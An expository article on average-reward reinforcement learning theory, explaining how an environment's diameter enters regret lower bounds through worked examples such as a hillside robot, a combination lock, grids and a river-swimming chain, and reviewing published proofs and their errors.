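# How diameter limits reinforcement learning in large environments: travel time, regret and sample efficiency

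## What do regret and diameter measure?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent or a learner, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows, receives a reward (a number that scores the outcome) and adjusts its behaviour. It starts out ignorant, so it makes mistakes and loses reward. *Regret* measures this loss, and much of the theory concerns how much of it is unavoidable and which features of the environment determine the amount. The number of states and actions is an obvious candidate. A less obvious one is how long the agent needs to get from one part of the environment to another, and above all back to a place where it was doing well. The *diameter* of the environment measures this travel time.

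The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states, the situations the agent can be in, and A actions available in each state. Every action yields a reward and a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The learner knows which states and actions exist but has to learn the rewards and probabilities. All rewards here lie between 0 and 1.

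This section uses one small example, a robot on a hillside with a bottom, middle and top ledge. The robot has two actions, climbing and letting go. Climbing lifts it one ledge with probability 1/10 and otherwise leaves it where it is. On the top ledge, climbing just keeps it there. Letting go drops it to the bottom from any ledge. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins on the top ledge and 0 for every other step. The example has S = 3 states and A = 2 actions.

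A *policy* is a fixed rule that says which action to take in each state, and its *average reward* is the reward it earns per step in the long run. "Always climb" eventually reaches the top and stays there, so its average reward is 1, the best possible. "Always let go" earns 0. A robot that repeatedly climbs to the top and lets go spends about 20 steps climbing for each step on top, so its average reward is about 1/21. The starting ledge doesn't affect these averages, because twenty steps without reward at the start barely change an average over a million steps.

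### Regret

Regret after T steps is T times the best average reward, minus the reward the learner collected. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, chose this measure because they cared about performance during learning. Much other work evaluates only the final policy. By that standard, a learner that fell off the hill a thousand times before settling at the top would look perfect, but its regret would include the reward it lost in every fall.

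Suppose the robot starts on the top ledge, knows nothing about its environment, and lets go five times over 1,000 steps to see what happens, climbing back each time. Each fall and climb takes about 20 steps, during which it earns no reward. It collects roughly 900 in total, while the best average reward would have given 1,000, so its regret is about 100.

The most important property of regret is how it grows with T. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing the same average amount per step and has in effect learned nothing. If it grows like √T, four times as many steps bring only twice the regret, so the average loss per step halves.

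Even a robot that knows the hillside perfectly has a regret of about 20 if it starts at the bottom, because it has to climb before it can collect any reward. Jaksch and colleagues point out that such discrepancies stay small, because the best expected total reward that any algorithm can reach differs from T times the best average reward by a term of the order of the diameter, and that term does not grow with T.

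### Diameter

The *hitting time* of a state is the number of steps until the agent first reaches it. It depends on luck, so the useful quantity is its expected value, and it depends on the policy as well. For the diameter, Jaksch and colleagues take a pair of states, find the policy that makes the expected trip from one to the other as short as possible, and then look for the pair whose shortest trip is longest:

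D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of ( min over policies π of the expected hitting time of s′ from s under π )

Because the minimum is taken inside the maximum, the agent may use a different policy for each pair of states. The travel times for the six trips on the hillside are as follows.

| Trip | Quickest way | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom to middle | Climb | 10 |
| Bottom to top | Climb, and go on climbing from the middle | 20 |
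| Middle to top | Climb | 10 |
| Middle to bottom | Let go | 1 |
| Top to bottom | Let go | 1 |
| Top to middle | Let go, then climb | 11 |

The diameter is 20. From the middle ledge, the fastest way to the top is to climb and the fastest way to the bottom is to let go, so no single fixed policy can do both. The definition allows a different policy for each destination, since it measures how far apart two places are for someone who knows the terrain and has chosen where to go.

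Because these travel times are averages, the diameter need not be a whole number, and randomness can shorten it. Any deterministic MDP with four states and two actions per state has a diameter of at least 2, but Jaksch and colleagues show one of the same size with some random moves and a diameter of 3/2.

Many reinforcement learning experiments run in episodes, so a mistake affects at most the rest of one episode. The learner in this theory is never reset. If the robot on the top ledge lets go, it must climb back, and that one exploratory action loses it 20 steps of reward, which is the full diameter. The loss can't be much worse than that, because an agent that knows the environment can get from wherever it lands to wherever it wants to be in at most D expected steps, and it forfeits at most 1 unit of reward per step. (The exact loss from a bad position, measured by the bias span, is often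 smaller than D.) In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner write that the learner "may suffer regret D for such exploration". A single fall would be tolerable, but outcomes are random, so the learner often has to repeat an experiment many times before it can trust the result, and it may lose reward on the way back each time.

A diameter can also be infinite. If the hillside had a pit that no action led out of, the expected time from the pit to the top would be infinite. A learner that didn't know about the pit could discover it only by stepping in, and would then lose reward on every remaining step. An MDP with finite diameter is *communicating*, meaning that from every state, some policy leads to every other state. The best average reward in such an MDP is the same wherever the agent starts, so regret can be measured against a single number. Several earlier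 analyses used a stronger condition, which required *every* policy to reach every state eventually. The hillside without the pit is communicating but doesn't meet the stronger condition, because a robot that always climbs never returns to the bottom.

The diameter D can be infinite even when the unreachable state poses no danger. A fourth ledge that no action leads to would be harmless, but it would make D infinite because nobody could travel there. Jaksch and colleagues concede that their bounds then become vacuous and that their algorithm, UCRL2, fails. UCRL2 is optimistic, planning for the most rewarding of all the environments that fit its data. It therefore keeps assuming that the unseen ledge gives the maximum reward and that some action has a tiny chance of leading there.

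### Reading the bounds

Papers in this field usually state results as orders of growth, which leave out constants. O(f) regret is at most some constant times f. This is an *upper bound*, and it typically applies to one particular algorithm. Ω(f) regret is at least some constant times f, a *lower bound* that typically applies to all algorithms. Θ(f) means that both bounds hold. A tilde, as in Õ(f), means that logarithmic factors are left out too.

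Jaksch and colleagues bound the regret of UCRL2 by Õ(DS√(AT)). The full theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most 34·DS√(AT log(T/δ)), so the Õ notation omits a logarithm and a factor of 34. They also prove a lower bound of Ω(√(DSAT)). Specifically, for any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least 20 log_A S and any T of at least DSA, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which the algorithm's expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT), whatever the initial state.

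The constant 0.015 keeps the guaranteed loss modest. With 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 200, the theorem applies from T = 200,000 steps, where it guarantees a regret of at least 3,000, or 1.5% of the largest reward the learner could have earned. After 20 million steps the guaranteed regret is 30,000, and the loss per step has shrunk to 0.15%. The bound is more important for how it scales with the diameter. If the diameter is four times as large and everything else stays the same, the unavoidable regret doubles.

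### The worst environment and the one in front of you

The words "there is an MDP" are important in that theorem and easy to overlook. The simplest illustration of their role is a two-armed bandit, an MDP with one state and two actions, such as a choice between two slot machines that pay one coin with different, unknown probabilities. There is nowhere to travel, so diameter plays no part.

A learner that always plays the left machine has zero expected regret if the left machine is the better one, so no positive lower bound on regret can hold for *every* learner in that bandit. But in a bandit where the right machine pays 0.2 more per play, the same learner's expected regret grows by 0.2 with every play. A *minimax* lower bound shows that, for every learner, a stated class of environments contains at least one in which that learner does badly. That environment may differ from learner to learner.

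The bad environment also depends on how long the learner plays. Suppose it plays T = 10,000 times. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the machines takes about 1/0.2² = 25 plays, up to a constant factor, so a sensible learner soon stops playing the worse machine. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 plays, which is the whole run. A learner that cannot tell the machines apart will play the worse one about half the time and lose around 50 coins. The learner won't detect a difference of 0.0001 either, but will lose at most one coin in total. The most harmful difference is therefore near 1/√T, which shrinks as T grows, and it produces a regret of order √T.

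Jaksch and colleagues prove the lower bound for MDPs in a similar way, by hiding one slightly better action among many and making its advantage smaller as T grows. For one fixed environment, they prove that the expected regret of UCRL2 grows only with log T, with a leading term proportional to D²S²A/g, where g is the gap in average reward between the best policy and the next best. Since log T eventually falls below any multiple of √T, the √(DSAT) lower bound cannot hold in any fixed communicating environment for all T and all learners. It limits the regret a designer can guarantee when they know only S, A and D and must allow for any environment with those values.

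Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) presents the theorem as a "universal" lower bound and says it means that all learning algorithms have regret that eventually increases with √D. This wording can suggest that the bound holds in every environment, but the theorem is universal only over algorithms. Specialists do distinguish the two kinds of regret. Boone's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Regrets in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), covers minimax regret (the "model independent" setting) and regret in a given environment (the "model dependent" setting) in separate parts.

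### The claim about scale

The distinction matters because people have drawn large conclusions from the √(DSAT) bound. Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, apply it to agents that must keep learning across many tasks in ever larger environments. They argue roughly that regret is at least of order √(DSAT), and that the diameter rarely grows as slowly as the logarithm of the number of states in practical problems. More typically it grows polynomially, at least as fast as some power of S. They conclude that when an environment gets bigger, regret rises by more than the extra states alone would suggest.

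If D grows like √S, multiplying the number of states by 100 raises the bound about 32-fold. With a fixed diameter, the bound would rise tenfold.

The regret bound concerns a worst-case environment chosen separately for each learner, while this argument's conclusion concerns whole families of environments that people enlarge for practical reasons. Riemer and colleagues derive the polynomial growth through mixing time, the number of steps until a policy's behaviour no longer depends noticeably on where it started. When they restate the lower bound, they replace D with the longest expected travel time between two states when the agent follows the optimal policy, whatever the destination. On the hillside D is 20, but the optimal policy climbs to the top and never comes down, so its expected travel time from top to bottom is infinite. Their assumptions rule out infinite values but do not make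 the two quantities equal.

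## Why must regret grow with the diameter?

On the hillside, a robot that lets go of the top ledge loses about 20 steps of reward, the full diameter. Jaksch and colleagues proved the √(DSAT) lower bound with an environment where the learner falls equally often whatever it does, so its regret doesn't come from risking such falls to explore. A wrong decision there loses about a thousandth of one step's reward. The regret adds up because the learner makes tens of millions of decisions and can't find out in time which ones are wrong.

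The theorem requires S and A to be at least 10, D to be at least 20 log_A S, and T to be at least DSA. With fewer than DSA steps, √(DSAT) is larger than T, which is the most a learner can lose at 1 per step. The condition on D ensures that S states can fit within the diameter, because A actions can reach only a limited number of states in a few steps. No MDP has a diameter below log_A S − 3. Requiring at least 10 states and 10 actions keeps some correction terms in the proof small.

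We can illustrate the proof with the earlier case of 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 200, using a run of T = 10⁸ steps, far more than the theorem requires.

### One slightly better action

The building block of the proof has two states. Every action earns 0 in the *empty* state and 1 in the *rewarding* state. From the rewarding state, the learner drops back to the empty state with probability δ = 4/D at each step, whichever action it takes. (This δ is not the error probability in the guarantee for UCRL2.) From the empty state, every action leads to the rewarding state with probability δ, except for one good action, which does so with a slightly higher probability, δ + ε. The learner doesn't know which action is the good one.

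With D = 200, δ is 0.02, so a crossing in either direction takes 50 steps on average. A learner that uses only ordinary actions spends half its time in each state and earns an average reward of 1/2. One that always uses the good action earns (δ + ε)/(2δ + ε). For T = 10⁸, ε is 0.00004 in the proof, so the best average reward is about 0.5005.

A learner in the rewarding state collects 1 per step for about 50 steps before it drops to the empty state, which is 25 more than it would collect in that time at the long-run average of 1/2 per step. Being in the rewarding state rather than the empty one is therefore worth about 25. An ordinary action has a 0.00004 smaller chance of reaching the rewarding state than the good action, so choosing it once lowers expected reward by 0.00004 × 25 = 0.001.

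### Copies joined by a tree

To prove the theorem for 100 states, Jaksch and colleagues make S/2 = 50 copies of the two-state building block and put the good action in only one of them. In each copy, ⌊(A − 1)/2⌋ = 4 actions could be the good one, which makes 200 candidates in all. Another five actions are for travel. They earn nothing, always work, and connect the empty states in a tree, with one action leading towards the root and four leading away from it.

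The longest trip is between the rewarding states of two distant copies. The learner waits about 50 steps to drop out of the first, walks at most 6 steps through the tree, and waits about 50 steps to cross into the second. The total is at most about 106 steps, well within the permitted 200, and nearly all of it is spent waiting for a random event. The theorem is stated for an MDP with diameter D, but the proof builds one whose diameter is at most D.

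In the proof, Jaksch and colleagues merge all the empty states into one, so the learner can switch between copies without travelling. This makes the problem easier without changing the best average reward, which a policy reaches by staying in the copy with the good action. Any lower bound on regret in the easier problem therefore also holds in the original. The merged problem is a single two-state environment with 200 candidate actions.

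### Too few trials

Suppose the learner tries all 200 candidate actions equally often. It spends about half of its 10⁸ steps in the empty state, so each candidate gets about 250,000 trials. An ordinary action succeeds about 5,000 times, give or take 70 by chance. The good action succeeds about 5,010 times, which is too small a difference to pick it out of the 200.

In n trials, an ordinary action succeeds about nδ times, with a random spread of about √(nδ), and the good action succeeds about nε more times. This advantage exceeds the spread once n passes about δ/ε², which is 12.5 million here. In its 50 million visits to the empty state, the learner could try four of the 200 candidates that many times.

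A proof has to cover every learner, including those that focus on promising candidates as the data come in. Jaksch and colleagues therefore compare a world where all 200 candidates are ordinary with one that is identical except that one particular candidate is good. The learner can behave differently in the two worlds only because of what it saw when it tried that candidate.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the evidence by how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. One trial contributes at most ε²/δ, here 8 × 10⁻⁸, so 250,000 trials contribute at most 0.02. A standard inequality then implies that the learner can use the candidate at most (T/2)·√(2 × 0.02) = 10 million times more in the world where it is good than in the world where it is not. The learner therefore uses the good action at most about 10.25 million times, averaged over the 200 places where that action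 might be.

A learner that never used the good action would lose about 0.0005 per step, or 50,000 in total. Each use of the good action wins back about 0.001. The proof allows 0.002 because it overestimates the time spent in the empty state, but even at that rate the learner recovers only about 20,500. Subtracting this from 50,000 and making some small corrections leaves a regret of about 29,000. This is an average over 200 possible positions of the good action, so the learner must lose at least that much in at least one position, which proves that the MDP described in the theorem exists.

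As with the two slot machines, regret is largest when the advantage ε is just too small for the learner to detect. The proof uses ε = (1/5)·√(kA′/(D′T)), where k is the number of copies, A′ the number of candidates per copy and D′ = 1/δ = D/4 the expected crossing time. For a run 100 times as long, ε would be ten times smaller.

### Checking the constant

The last line of the proof gives an expected regret above 0.015·√(D′kA′T). In the example, D′ = 50 and kA′ = 200, so this lower bound is 15,000. It is smaller than the 29,000 from the direct calculation because the constant 0.015 also has to work for the smallest case, which has only 20 candidates.

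The theorem's bound, however, is 0.015·√(DSAT), which is about 67,000 in the example. The two formulas differ because D′ is a quarter of D, k is half of S and A′ is a little less than half of A, so D′kA′ is at most DSA/16, and in the example it is DSA/20 because of rounding. The printed proof therefore supports only about a quarter of the stated constant, between 0.003 and 0.004. A learner that ignores the good action altogether loses only 50,000 in this environment, so no refinement of the argument could prove a regret of 67,000 with the same ε. At T = 200,000 the proof gives a regret of about 670, while the theorem as stated gives 3,000.

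This slip affects the constant but not the growth rate. A newer construction, in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026), also recovers the stated constant for most cases of interest. It uses the same two-state blocks more efficiently. Its binary tree needs only three travel actions per state, which leaves seven candidates per copy in the example instead of four. It also sets δ = 2/(D − L), where L is the longest walk through the tree, so a crossing takes 95 steps instead of 50 and the diameter comes close to its limit.

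Shihab and colleagues prove a regret lower bound of 0.0200·√(DSAT) for the class of MDPs with diameter at most D. The bound holds when S is even and at least 40, A is at least 10, D is at least 8(L + 1) and T is at least 25·DSA. The example meets these conditions, since L is 10, and its lower bound is about 89,000. Under stricter conditions, including at least 100 states and 100 actions, the constant rises to 0.0291. They describe these figures as improvements of up to 94% on the published 0.015. The improvement is several times larger when measured against the constant that the 2010 proof establishes.

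Even with the better constants, the lower bounds are far below the regret observed in practice. Shihab and colleagues compared their lower bound with the average regret in experiments on their own hard environments. In three settings the bounds were about 102, 276 and 884, while the observed regrets were about 31,900, 81,200 and 39,600, or roughly 45 to 310 times as large. The gap may reflect a weak learner as much as a weak bound, but it makes the lower bound a poor predictor of any particular algorithm's regret.

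Researchers have also extended the two-state design from problems without resets to episodic problems, in which the environment restarts every H steps. The first lower bounds derived this way lacked a complete proof, but *Minimax Lower Bounds for Episodic RL Revisited* contains a detailed one. Because the environment regularly returns to the same starting state, the average travel time between any two reachable states stays below 2H, so the episode length limits the diameter.

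### Where the square root of D comes from

Only the diameter changes in the table, which uses 100 states, 10 actions and 10⁸ steps throughout. The last column follows the final line of the 2010 proof.

| D | δ | ε | Trials to test one candidate (δ/ε²) | Regret if the learner never finds the good action | Guaranteed regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.00004 | 12.5 million | about 50,000 | 15,000 |
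| 800 | 0.005 | 0.00002 | 12.5 million | about 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,200 | 0.00125 | 0.00001 | 12.5 million | about 200,000 | 60,000 |

When the diameter is four times as large, a crossing takes four times as long, so being in the wrong state loses four times as much reward. This alone would make regret proportional to D. But successes are also rarer, so their count fluctuates less, and an advantage of 0.00004 is easier to detect against a success rate of 0.005 than against 0.02. The good action stays as hard to find as before only if its advantage, ε, is halved. Each mistake then loses twice as much reward on average, because the possible loss is four times as large and half as likely. The learner makes as many mistakes as before, so regret doubles.

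A learner that can't find the good action loses about ε/(4δ) per step. The largest ε that can go undetected for T steps among N candidates is of order √(δN/T). Multiplying the loss per step by T gives a regret of order √(NT/δ), which is of order √(DSAT) because N is proportional to SA and 1/δ is proportional to D. Jaksch and colleagues gave essentially this sketch in the conference version, without specifying the constant.

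The regret in an ordinary bandit with N slot machines has a lower bound of order √(NT) over T pulls. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) proves this step by step, with a constant of 1/24. The diameter argument adds only slow crossings to the bandit, which multiply its regret by the square root of the crossing time. The number of states matters only because more states give more candidates to search through.

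### Why the transitions have to be random

If the good action in the two-state block always worked and the others never did, a single trial would identify it. The proof needs their probabilities of success to differ slightly, because only a small difference takes millions of trials to detect.

Ortner, in *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions*, studied environments without this kind of randomness, where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. Because the learner knows this, it can map the whole environment by trying each action once in each state. Reaching an untried action takes at most S − 1 steps and trying it takes one more, so the mapping takes at most S steps for each of the SA state-action pairs, or at most 100,000 steps for 100 states and 10 actions.

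The learner may lose up to 1 per step while it maps the environment, for a total of at most 100,000. That limit is higher than the lower bound of 15,000 on regret in the random environment at T = 10⁸, so regret in deterministic environments is not always low. But the learner only has to map the environment once. At T = 10¹², mapping still adds at most 100,000 to regret, while the lower bound for the random environment has risen to 1.5 million.

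Once it has the map, the learner still has to find the best rewards, which may be random. Ortner's lower bound for this bandit-like problem is of order √(SAT), with no factor D. Ortner's upper bound does include D, because the learner has to travel when it switches between routes through the environment, but D multiplies only a term that grows with log T.

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) connects the two extremes with an upper bound whose main term grows with the accumulated variance of the transitions. This variance measures how much chance differences in the outcomes of actions affect future reward. At worst, the main term reaches the square-root rate. When transitions are deterministic and each action has a fixed reward, the variance is zero and the regret barely grows with T. A corridor with a thousand rooms has a very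 large diameter, but if its doors always work, its length alone can't produce the regret in the theorem.

### A stronger bound that failed

For several years the literature also contained a lower bound that grew in proportion to travel time rather than its square root. It came from *REGAL*, a paper in which Bartlett and Tewari proposed an algorithm of that name and replaced the diameter with smaller quantities. One of these is the *one-way diameter*, D_ow, which is the longest expected trip, by the best route, to the state with the best prospects. D_ow is never larger than D. If the hillside robot could not let go, it could never return to the bottom and D would be infinite, but D_ow would still be 20 because the robot could always climb to the top.

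Bartlett and Tewari claim in Theorem 6 that for any algorithm, any S and A, and any limit d on the one-way diameter, some MDP within that limit forces a regret of at least c₀·d·√(SAT) for every T above SA, where c₀ is a universal constant. If this were true, an environment with a hundred times the one-way diameter could force a hundred times the regret, instead of ten times. The theorem can't hold as stated, because when T is just above SA and d is large, the claimed regret exceeds T, which is more than any learner can lose. A stronger condition on T would fix this, but the proof has a more serious problem.

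Bartlett and Tewari only sketch the argument, which modifies the two-state block. The learner now moves from the empty state to the rewarding state with probability α, whatever action it takes. In the rewarding state, a hidden good action lowers the chance of returning to the empty state from δ to δ − ε. They set δ = α², so the learner spends most of its time in the rewarding state. They count about δ/ε² trials for each of the SA candidates, with each trial adding regret of about ε/(4α), and choose ε = δ√(SA/T). Multiplying these gives a total regret proportional to √(SAT)/α, where 1/α is the one-way diameter.

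The sketch's total includes regret from trials the learner doesn't have time to run. For example, with a one-way diameter of 10, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10⁸ steps, ε is about 0.00003, and testing one candidate takes about 10 million trials. Testing all 1,000 candidates would take about 10 billion trials, a hundred times the number of steps the learner has.

Osband and Van Roy acknowledged that their objection didn't pinpoint a wrong step. When they tried to make the sketch rigorous with the standard tools, they got only a bound of order √(D_ow·SAT). With Bartlett and Tewari's choice of δ = α², Osband and Van Roy's formula gives an even weaker bound of roughly √(SAT), which doesn't depend on travel time.

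Osband and Van Roy also suggested where the intuition goes wrong. One bad decision in the rewarding state can lose the learner up to D_ow in total, because it may spend D_ow steps getting back and lose up to 1 on each. The sketch in effect counts this full loss at every step until the learner finds the good action. But the full loss already includes the steps of the trip back, so the sketch counts those steps again, which they call a type of double-counting. They recommended treating Theorem 6 as a conjecture, and conjectured instead that some algorithm achieves √(DSAT) regret up to logarithmic factors, which would make √(DSAT) the best possible lower bound up to those factors.

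Jaksch and colleagues had already noticed that the claim was less dramatic than it looked, because in Bartlett and Tewari's example the ordinary diameter is the square of the one-way diameter. D_ow·√(SAT) therefore equals √(DSAT), and the two lower bounds agree. That comparison assumed the sketch was correct, though. *REGAL* contains another error, in an upper bound. According to *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the regret proof for the variant REGAL.D replaces the actual length of an episode with a guessed length. The guess is an upper bound on the actual length, but that step of the proof needs a lower bound.

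Better algorithms settled the dispute over the lower bound. Zamir and colleagues report that the algorithm in Zhang and Ji's *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) has a regret of Õ(√(H·SAT)) once T is large enough, where H is the bias span. Bartlett and Tewari had themselves proved that the bias span never exceeds the one-way diameter, so this regret grows at most with the square root of D_ow in every environment. The lower bound proportional to D_ow in Theorem 6 is therefore false. Because the one-way diameter never exceeds D, the result also confirms Osband and Van Roy's conjecture for long runs, at least for a learner that knows an upper bound on the span in advance.

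## How does the diameter grow as an environment gets larger?

Riemer and colleagues expect the diameter to grow polynomially with the number of states in most practical problems. Whether it does depends on how an environment's new states connect to its old ones.

### The slowest growth

An electronic lock with ten keys that remembers the last three digits typed has 1,000 states. Pressing 4 in state 123, for example, leads to state 234. Three presses are enough to get from any state to any other, and going from 000 to 111 takes all three, so the diameter D is 3. A lock that remembers six digits has a million states and a diameter of 6. For a lock of this kind with S states, the diameter is log₁₀ S, so multiplying the number of states by ten adds only one step.

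*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) uses this wiring to join copies of a two-state block like the one in the regret proof. With B linking actions, action c leads from copy j to copy B·j + c, wrapping around after the last copy. After k steps the agent can be in any of B^k consecutive copies, so it can reach every copy in about log_B S steps.

An environment with ten actions can't have a much smaller diameter than the lock. From any state, at most 10 states can be one step away and at most 100 two steps away. In an environment with 1,000 states, at least 889 must therefore be three or more steps away, which makes the average trip at least about 2.9 steps. Jaksch and colleagues prove that this average is a lower limit even when actions have random outcomes. Their simplified bound, log_A S − 3, is 0 for 1,000 states and 10 actions, so it is useful mainly for showing that the diameter can't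 grow more slowly than the logarithm of S.

Random outcomes only spread the travel time more evenly. In the four-state MDP with a diameter of 3/2, the three trips out of any state take 1, 3/2 and 3/2 steps on average, for a total of 4. In the best deterministic MDP of that size, they take 1, 1 and 2 steps, which also adds up to 4.

Logarithmic growth doesn't require careful design either. In *Diameter and Stationary Distribution of Random r-out Digraphs*, Addario-Berry, Balle and Perarnau (2015) studied networks of n states where each of r actions leads to a random state. The length of the longest trip grows like (1 + η) log_r n, where η depends only on r and is about 0.77 for two actions. With a million states and two actions, a typical trip takes about 20 steps and the longest about 35, because very few routes lead to some states.

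That figure leaves out pairs of states with no route between them. With two actions, about a fifth of the states lie outside the large region in which every state can reach every other, mostly because no action leads to them, so the whole MDP has an infinite diameter. An agent that enters the large region almost certainly can't leave it, and the diameter within it grows at the same rate.

An environment can also grow by adding parts that change independently. A panel of m on-off switches, where each action flips one switch, has 2^m states. The states farthest apart differ in every switch, so D = m. Twenty switches give about a million states and a diameter of 20.

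More switches also mean more actions on this panel, but the diameter can grow slowly without the extra actions. Suppose instead that the switches sit along a corridor of m rooms, one in each, and a robot can move left, move right or flip the switch in its room. The longest trips change every switch and bring the robot back to its starting room. They take 2(m − 1) moves and m flips, so D = 3m − 2. With 20 rooms there are about 21 million states, but the diameter is 58.

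The corridor with switches is more complicated than an empty one, but its diameter is tiny for its number of states. An empty corridor with 21 million rooms would have a diameter of about 21 million. Logarithmic growth comes from having many things to change, each within fairly easy reach, as in plenty of practical problems. Riemer and colleagues associate logarithmic diameters with simple problems, which doesn't fit this example, but they are mainly interested in environments that gain space or tasks, where the diameter grows differently.

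### Grids and the number of states within reach

A robot that moves one cell at a time on a square grid of side L needs L − 1 horizontal and L − 1 vertical moves to get from one corner to the opposite one, so the diameter is D = 2(L − 1). This is 18 for a 10 by 10 grid and 198 for a 100 by 100 grid. The larger grid has 100 times as many states and 11 times the diameter.

An m-dimensional grid with L cells to a side has S = L^m cells and a diameter of D = m(L − 1), so for a fixed number of dimensions the diameter is of order S^(1/m). A million cells have a diameter of 999,999 in a line, 1,998 in a square, 297 in a cube and 54 in a six-dimensional grid with ten cells to a side.

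The panel of switches is also a grid, with a side of 2 and one dimension per switch. A grid's diameter therefore grows polynomially with the number of states if its sides get longer, and logarithmically if it gains dimensions.

The grid formula is a case of a more general rule. Let the distance between two states be the number of steps the trip takes with perfect luck. The expected travel time can't be shorter than that. Now suppose that, from any state, at most c·r^m states lie within r steps, for some constants c and m. Since the agent can get everywhere within distance D, c·D^m must be at least S, which gives

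D ≥ (S/c)^(1/m)

On a square grid, at most 2r² + 2r + 1 cells lie within r steps of any cell. Reaching all 10,000 cells of a 100 by 100 grid therefore requires r to be at least 71, which gives a lower bound on the diameter. The true diameter is 198. The bound grows at the right rate but is too low by a constant factor.

The best support for the claim that diameters grow polynomially comes from movement through physical space. If the states are the positions of a single body that moves at limited speed, the number of positions it can reach grows at most like the cube of the travel time. The diameter must therefore grow at least like the cube root of the number of states S, whatever actions are available.

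How fast the diameter grows depends on whether different sequences of actions lead to different places. In DeepSea, a test environment, the agent moves down through a triangle of cells, choosing left or right at each layer. There are 2^r possible sequences of r actions from the top, but they lead to only r + 1 different cells. With n layers and a one-step return from the bottom to the top, DeepSea has n(n + 1)/2 states and a diameter of 2(n − 1), which is 18 for 55 states. On the lock, by contrast, different sequences of up to three keys mostly lead to different numbers.

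### Measured diameters

Most environments have no formula for the diameter, but a program can compute it if it knows the transition probabilities. For each destination, it solves for the shortest expected travel times T(s), which satisfy

T(s) = 1 + min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·T(s′), with T = 0 at the destination

The diameter is the largest T over all starting points and destinations. Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, used this method in Colosseum, their software package for testing learning algorithms. They estimate that the computation grows like S^3.5, so ten times as many states require roughly 3,000 times as much computation. Exact diameters are therefore available mainly for small environments.

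Conserva and Rauber measured the diameter of MiniGrid-Empty and found that it rose almost linearly with the number of states. MiniGrid-Empty is an open grid in which the agent can step forward, turn left or turn right. If the agent never restarts, the counting argument gives a slower rate. An L × L grid has four states per cell, one for each direction the agent can face, and its diameter is 2(L − 1) plus a few turns, which is of order √S for S states.

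Part of the difference may come from the set-up. The experiment used the episodic version, where the state includes the time within the episode, so a trip can include waiting for the next episode. Each curve was also rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and over a limited range of sizes a square root can look much like a straight line. The experiment is evidence that the diameter grows, but it is weak evidence for any particular exponent.

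They also varied how reliably actions work. If each action fails with probability l and leaves the agent where it is, every trip takes 1/(1 − l) times as long on average. The diameter of the 10 by 10 grid rises from 18 to 36 when half of all actions fail, and to 180 when nine in ten fail. This matches their finding that the diameter grows faster than linearly with l. Failures don't change the exponent of the diameter's growth with S, because they lengthen every trip by the same factor.

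In another MiniGrid environment, the agent uses a key to open a door between two rooms and can't close the door again. Without resets, the agent can never return to a state where the door is closed, so the diameter is infinite whatever the grid's size.

### Chains, where setbacks matter

Failures that push the agent backwards can increase the diameter much more. Suppose a swimmer is in a river with n + 1 resting places in a row. Each attempt to swim upstream moves the swimmer one place forward with probability p, moves them one place back with probability q, and otherwise leaves them where they are. Drifting downstream always works, so the diameter is the expected time to get from the lowest place to the highest.

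Let h_i be the expected number of steps from place i to place i + 1. The swimmer spends one step on the attempt. With probability q it ends up one place lower and has to regain place i before trying again, which takes h_(i−1) + h_i steps in all. With probability 1 − p − q it is still in place i and needs another h_i. Therefore

h_i = 1 + q(h_(i−1) + h_i) + (1 − p − q)h_i

which simplifies to

h_i = 1/p + (q/p)·h_(i−1)

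The swimmer can't be pushed back from the lowest place, so h_0 = 1/p. Adding up the h_i gives the diameter.

With p = 0.35 and q = 0.05, each advance after the first few takes about 1/(p − q) = 3.3 steps. Ten advances take about 33 steps and twenty about 66, so the diameter grows linearly with the number of states. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Bourel, Maillard and Talebi, 2020) reports diameters for RiverSwim, a standard test environment of this kind, ranging from 14.72 with 6 states to 328.06 with 100. The recursion reproduces both figures if the swimmer leaves the lowest place with probability 0.6 instead of 0.35.

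With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, the swimmer is more likely to move back than to advance. The first four advances take 5, 15, 35 and 75 steps, and each later one takes a little more than twice as long as the one before. Ten advances take 10,180 steps and twenty take about 10.5 million. In the intermediate case, p = q = 0.2, ten advances take 275 steps and twenty take 1,050, so the diameter grows roughly with the square of S.

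All these chains have the same states and the same distances. The counting argument gives only a lower limit of 10 steps for ten advances and 20 for twenty, and it can't be used to tell a river that takes 66 steps to swim up from one that takes 10 million. A queue that gains or loses one job at a time is also such a chain, and *Reinforcement Learning and Regret Bounds for Admission Control* (2024) shows that its diameter is at least the time an empty queue takes to fill.

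### Rooms

Riemer and colleagues illustrate their claim with grid worlds made of rooms. They state growth rates for the optimal policy's travel time, while the figures here are for the diameter. In their simplest example, a single d by d grid, both quantities are at least of order d, or √S.

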